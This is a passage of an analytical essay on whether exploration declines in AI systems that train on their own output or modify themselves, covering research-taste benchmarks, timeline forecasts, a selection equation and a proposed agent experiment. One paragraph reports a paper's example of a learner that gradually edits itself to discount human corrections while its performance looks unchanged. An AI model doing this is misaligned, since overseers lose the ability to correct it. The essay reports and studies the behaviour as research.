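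This theorem addresses the danger that a system's capacity will outgrow its data, which is a different problem from declining exploration. But the safeguard does eventually end self-modification, because each accepted edit must reduce the true error by at least a fixed margin τ. The number of accepted edits therefore can't exceed the total possible reduction divided by τ. If the error starts at 0.40, the best achievable error is 0.20 and τ is 0.01, the system can accept at most 20 edits. It could still test new edits indefinitely, and more data would justify a higher capacity limit, which could make further edits acceptable.

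A later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), describes how a system could lose the ability to learn from correction while still performing well. Its example is a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually edits itself to give corrections less weight. If each edit halved that weight, a correction would have about 3% of its original effect after five edits. A small synthetic study in the paper found that visible performance could stay nearly the same while corrections lost their effect.

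The usual measures of exploration could miss this kind of damage. A system that had stopped learning from some kinds of feedback might still produce varied answers and try unfamiliar actions, so its entropy and solution coverage could stay high. To detect the problem, researchers would need to give the system new information and measure how much its later behaviour changed.

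## What measured decline says about future self-modifying systems

Measurements of declining exploration could bear on three forecasts. Systems that train on their own output could stall because their attempts become too alike. Research done by AI systems could narrow to a few kinds of idea, or it could speed up. And a mature self-modifying system could stop exploring for good, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Existing measurements are good evidence about stalling, partial evidence about research and very weak evidence about a permanent stop, because the causes differ:

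| Forecast | Why exploration would decline | Measurement that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training stalls | Training reinforces the answers a model already gives often | Solution coverage and pairwise diversity, round by round |
| AI-run research narrows | AI researchers propose similar experiments or keep refining one idea | Number of different ideas across many projects |
| A self-modifying system stops for good | The system judges that more exploration isn't worth what it costs | How the system sets its own exploration when the horizon or the world changes |

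### Self-training that runs out of variety

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that in reinforcement learning in general, exploration determines which policies the reward function evaluates, so training can draw only on what the model tries.

Suppose a method accounts for 2% of a model's attempts, the model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and the method's share halves every round. After five rounds, the chance that the method appears at least once on a given problem falls from 48% to 2%. But if the training set has 1,000 problems, the method still appears on about 20 of them. A large training set therefore delays the complete loss of a method that rarely appears on any single problem.

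Solution coverage is more relevant to this forecast than entropy, since training with GTPO drove entropy almost to zero while most of the models' strategies survived. The forecast holds only while the training recipe stays the same. B-STaR changed the temperature and Entrocraft controlled entropy, and both kept models improving after comparable runs had slowed. A self-modifying system could make such changes itself, and Hyperagents has already written rules that increase exploration when progress stalls. Measured decline is therefore good evidence that a fixed training loop will stall, but weaker evidence that a system able to change its own loop will.

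A self-improvement loop can also stall because few improvements remain to be found. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which the easy discoveries soon run out and an amount of work w improves an AI only by log(w). If the AI adds that gain to its next round of work, it gets log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms and w at 1,000, reinvesting the gain raises the result only from 6.908 to 6.915.

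A performance curve can go flat because the training loop is short of variety, or because the remaining gains are small or beyond the model's reach. Researchers could tell these cases apart by adding solutions from an earlier checkpoint or a different model to the training data. If the score starts to rise again, the loop was short of variety. If it doesn't, the second explanation may be right.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

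A researcher explores by choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models do this on eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the same job and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

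The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that.

The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's, it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. At these rates, after a year models would reach a given score 16 times as fast, but their final score would be only 1.8 times as high. Models could therefore quickly get faster at reaching results that people can already get, while only slowly improving on those results.

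Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a model with web access sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned** submissions follow an existing recipe.
- **Composed** submissions combine published components in a new way.
- **Modified** submissions change the structure of at least one component.
- **Invented** submissions contain a component that doesn't exist in the literature.

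None of the 540 was classed as Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so none of those was Invented either. The lack of inventions may therefore have more to do with the tasks and the 40-hour limit than with the models.

Newer models tend to explore more widely than older ones. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, and runs with higher multipliers generally had more Composed and Modified submissions. Newer models also persist for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen submission after the first 30 hours of computation, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 switched to exploitation early, mostly adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

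These labels describe one submission at a time, though, so they don't measure variety. Thirty submissions could all be labeled Composed even if they all combined the same two components. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task, so a researcher with access to the records could count the different approaches across the six runs.

The transcripts also show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. A researcher who mistakes luck for progress can build on a poor idea and abandon a better one.

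A drop in the number of experiments would be ambiguous, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. As their predictions improve, routine experiments yield less useful information, so a good AI researcher would run fewer of them without considering fewer ideas.

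### Choosing the questions

*TasteVal* gives every model a fixed problem and a reliable score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, although with so few tasks chance could explain either drop. The two fell by similar proportions, so there is no sign that models are improving more slowly at the harder version.

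Models do worse when they have to choose the problem as well. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of human research but fell far behind in the concrete approaches. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

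Models also have difficulty judging other people's proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

None of these tests measures variety directly, and two of them could penalise it. *IdeaTaste* gives credit for resembling later human work, so a good idea that no human group pursued would score badly. *TASTE* rewards agreement with human preferences. A model could therefore score badly on either test because its ideas are dull or because they are unusual.

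Two broader assessments also found that AI research is not fully automated. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers "No" based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases its conclusion on two case studies, though it says agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. The *TasteVal* results fit their description, because the rapid improvement comes from tasks with quick and reliable scores. But a gap measured at one time doesn't show how long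 performance on open-ended tasks will lag.

### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasters care about the choice of experiments because it affects how much a laboratory learns from its computing power. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on computing power, and cites the *AI 2027* scenario's claim that research would hit sharply diminishing returns without better selection of experiments.

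Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by the group that wrote *AI 2027*. The probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each round of progress faster than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on small tasks with clean scores.

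The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. This is evidence for acceleration, but exploration could still be narrowing, because a laboratory that concentrated on one productive idea could move very fast until the idea was exhausted.

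The AI Futures Model has no separate term for variety of ideas. It combines the research taste of a laboratory's human and AI staff into a single quantity. Yudkowsky's 2013 scenarios also have no such term. They differ from one another in k, the return on reinvesting intelligence in further improvement.

A term for the variety of ideas being tested could make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose two laboratories each run ten experiments, and each experiment has a 10% chance of a breakthrough. The first laboratory tests ten unrelated ideas, so its chance of at least one breakthrough is about 65%. The second uses all ten experiments to test the same idea, which either works or doesn't, so its chance is only 10%. A model that uses only the average quality of the proposals would give both laboratories the same forecast.

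A rate of diminishing returns can partly account for the effect of variety, because research slows down when everyone pursues the same ideas. But a rate estimated from the past reflects research by many people with different training and opinions. The estimate would be too optimistic if thousands of copies of one model took over the work and thought more alike than those people did, and too pessimistic if the copies searched more widely.

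### From today's models to a permanent stop

To get from measurements of current models to the forecast of Yudkowsky and Soares, all of these claims have to hold:

1. Exploration declines as current models train.
2. The cause of the decline would also act on a system that controls its own learning.
3. A decline in one model means a decline in the larger system it belongs to.
4. The speed of the decline carries over from one training recipe to another.
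5. The decline ends in a complete stop, and nothing reverses it.

Many experiments support the claim that exploration declines in current models, despite exceptions such as the DAPO runs in which entropy rose, but the rest of the argument is much weaker.

Training pressure reduces exploration in language models, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect their system to decide to stop exploring. Zhou and Li's Countdown models no longer began certain solutions that they could still complete, but they had not judged the value of those solutions.

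Training pressure could still affect a self-modifying system. If it trained its successors by reinforcement learning, they might lose variety without any of them deciding to explore less. Early training could also determine whether the system values discovery for its own sake, which is one of the premises in dispute. Current measurements would then be relevant, but they would support a different argument, that exploration ends by accident.

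Exploration in a single model can also be a poor measure of exploration in a group. If ten copies of a model each settle on a different method, each copy's choice has zero entropy, but the group's has an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten methods. Laboratories also replace their models, and persistence can increase from one model to the next even if exploration declines while each one trains. In *TasteVal*, for example, the share of runs that kept improving late was twice as high for Fable 5.1 as for GPT-5.

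The measured speeds of decline vary too much to apply to future self-modifying systems. In runs where the half-life of entropy can be calculated, it ranged from about 8 to 276 steps, and changing one clipping threshold could make entropy rise instead of fall. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines another source of variation, the tendencies a model already has when reinforcement learning begins, which "rich-get-richer" dynamics can amplify.

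Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows why it is risky to extend a curve without understanding its cause. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor six inches at a time. The neutron level rose after each pull and then flattened. Fermi had calculated that the level would keep rising after the next pull, of twelve inches, and it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Anyone relying on the earlier readings would have predicted another plateau. An AI system's exploration could rise or fall just as abruptly if the system gained control over its own learning.

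A finite experiment also can't establish that exploration has stopped permanently, because an ideal learner may go hundreds of thousands of rounds between trials of an inferior option. The forecast doesn't require a visible decline beforehand either, since exploration in the cheesecake example stays high until it ends. In the online resource for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI without any curiosity drive that "randomly pokes at its environment". Such a system would look curious for as long as it judged the investigations worthwhile.

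### Measuring the pressure that training applies

Researchers can partly measure whether a decline in exploration comes from training or from a system's own decision. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some of a model's traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training pipelines. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned behaviour more common, so that developers can change those pressures instead of suppressing the behaviour. Trying a second method before answering is also a trait, so researchers could use the framework to study exploration.

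A simple equation from the theory of natural selection shows how this kind of accounting can work. Suppose each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to that probability and to the answer's advantage. The share f of answers with a given trait then changes by about

Δf ≈ η f(1 − f)(A₁ − A₀)

where η is the learning rate, A₁ is the average advantage of answers with the trait, and A₀ is the average advantage of the others.

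Imagine that 30% of a model's answers try a second method. These answers are correct more often, which earns them 0.05 more reward on average. But they are also longer, and a penalty for length takes away 0.15. The two pressures on the trait are:

| Source of pressure | Difference in average reward | Change in the trait's share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +0.05 | +0.0105η |
| Length penalty | −0.15 | −0.0315η |
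| Total | −0.10 | −0.0210η |

The trait becomes rarer even though it helps the model find correct answers, and the breakdown shows that it would spread if the length penalty were removed. A researcher who saw only the falling share might conclude that trying a second method had stopped being useful.

The equation leaves out the chance loss of rare answers and the effect that changing one kind of answer can have on others in a real network. Breaking down a decline in this way would still help test the inference. If training pressures account for all of a measured decline, the decline is not evidence about what the system would choose for itself. A system like Hyperagents avoids these pressures during the run because its language model has fixed weights.

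### How much an observed decline should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far an observation should move a belief. It multiplies the odds that the forecast is true by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the forecast is true) / P(observation if it is false)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a mature self-modifying system will stop exploring for good. The reader thinks a decline in today's models is 90% likely if this forecast is true and 85% likely if it is false. The figures are close because training pressure would cause a decline either way and because even an ideal learner explores less as it learns more. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so observing a decline raises the reader's probability from 50% to about 51%.

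| Observation | Probability if the forecast is true | Probability if it is false | A 50% belief becomes | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration declines in current models | 90% | 85% | 51% | 10.5% |
| It doesn't decline | 10% | 15% | 40% | 7% |
| A result three times as likely under the forecast | 60% | 20% | 75% | 25% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. A reader who thought a decline was only 60% likely if the forecast were false would raise their confidence in the forecast from 50% to 60%. But it's hard to justify a figure that low when the ordinary mathematics of training already predicts a decline.

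More studies of the same kind wouldn't help much. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise a 50% belief in the forecast to 64%. But training runs that all narrow for the same reason aren't independent evidence about a system that decides for itself, so once the first few have established that training narrows models, the rest add almost nothing to the forecast. Raising a 50% belief to 75% takes a result that is three times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false.

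### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Such a result would have to come from a system that controls its own exploration. Researchers could use an agent built like Hyperagents, with fixed weights and editable code, and let it write the rule that decides when to try something uncertain. It would choose repeatedly among methods with noisy payoffs, and every trial of an inferior method would lose it some reward. The experiment would vary two things:

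1. **The horizon.** The agent learns at the start that it has 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rounds, or that there is no set end.
2. **The world.** In some runs the payoffs never change. In others the agent's favourite method gets worse halfway through, or a neglected method becomes the best, with or without an announcement.

Five versions of the world and four horizons make 20 conditions, so with 20 runs of each, the experiment would need 400 runs. In an extra set of runs, the researchers would wait until the agent had almost stopped exploring and then tell it that the run would last ten times longer.

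The announcement matters because an agent that has almost stopped exploring can miss a change, even if it learns well. If the agent is told about the change and still doesn't explore, a lack of information about it can't be the reason.

The possible explanations predict different patterns:

| What controls exploration | If the stated horizon is longer | After an announced change | If the run is extended |
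|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation of the value of information | Explores for longer | Explores again | Explores again |
| A habit left by training | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |
| A desire to make discoveries | Explores throughout | Keeps exploring | Keeps exploring |
| A permanent switch | May explore for longer before switching | Doesn't resume | Doesn't resume |

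An agent that explores by calculation and one that permanently switches exploration off would behave alike in a fixed world with a known end, but changing the world or extending the horizon could distinguish them. If the agent then resumed exploring, the result would support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a system can explore by calculation, without a curiosity drive. It would also suggest that the stop lasts only as long as the world and the horizon stay the same.

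How much a restart should shift belief between the two explanations would depend on how much their predictions differ. If an agent that calculates would resume exploring in 90% of runs after an announced change, and one acting from habit would do so in 30%, a single restart would favor calculation over habit by a likelihood ratio of 3. Further runs of the same agent would mainly make the estimate of its restart rate more precise. Testing agents built on different language models would provide more independent evidence.

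The researchers should also record every edit to the code that controls exploration, so they can tell whether an agent has set its exploration rate to zero or deleted the code it would need to start exploring again. Comparing the agent's choices with those of a standard bandit algorithm would show whether exploring at each point was reasonable.

Language models know the textbook strategies, which makes the results harder to interpret. Hyperagents wrote itself a schedule that became cautious as the last cycles approached, as the calculation predicts, but it could have copied common advice. The experiment should therefore include tasks where the familiar formula gives a bad answer. For instance, if one method's result revealed the payoffs of several others, an agent that treated each method as unrelated would explore far too much.

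Today's agents may also calculate the value of information badly, so if they don't resume exploring, the cause could be poor reasoning. Researchers could give some agents a tool that computes the value of each trial correctly. If those agents resumed exploring and the others didn't, the obstacle would be the agents' own calculations. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether agents rely more on such calculations as they become more capable, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict.
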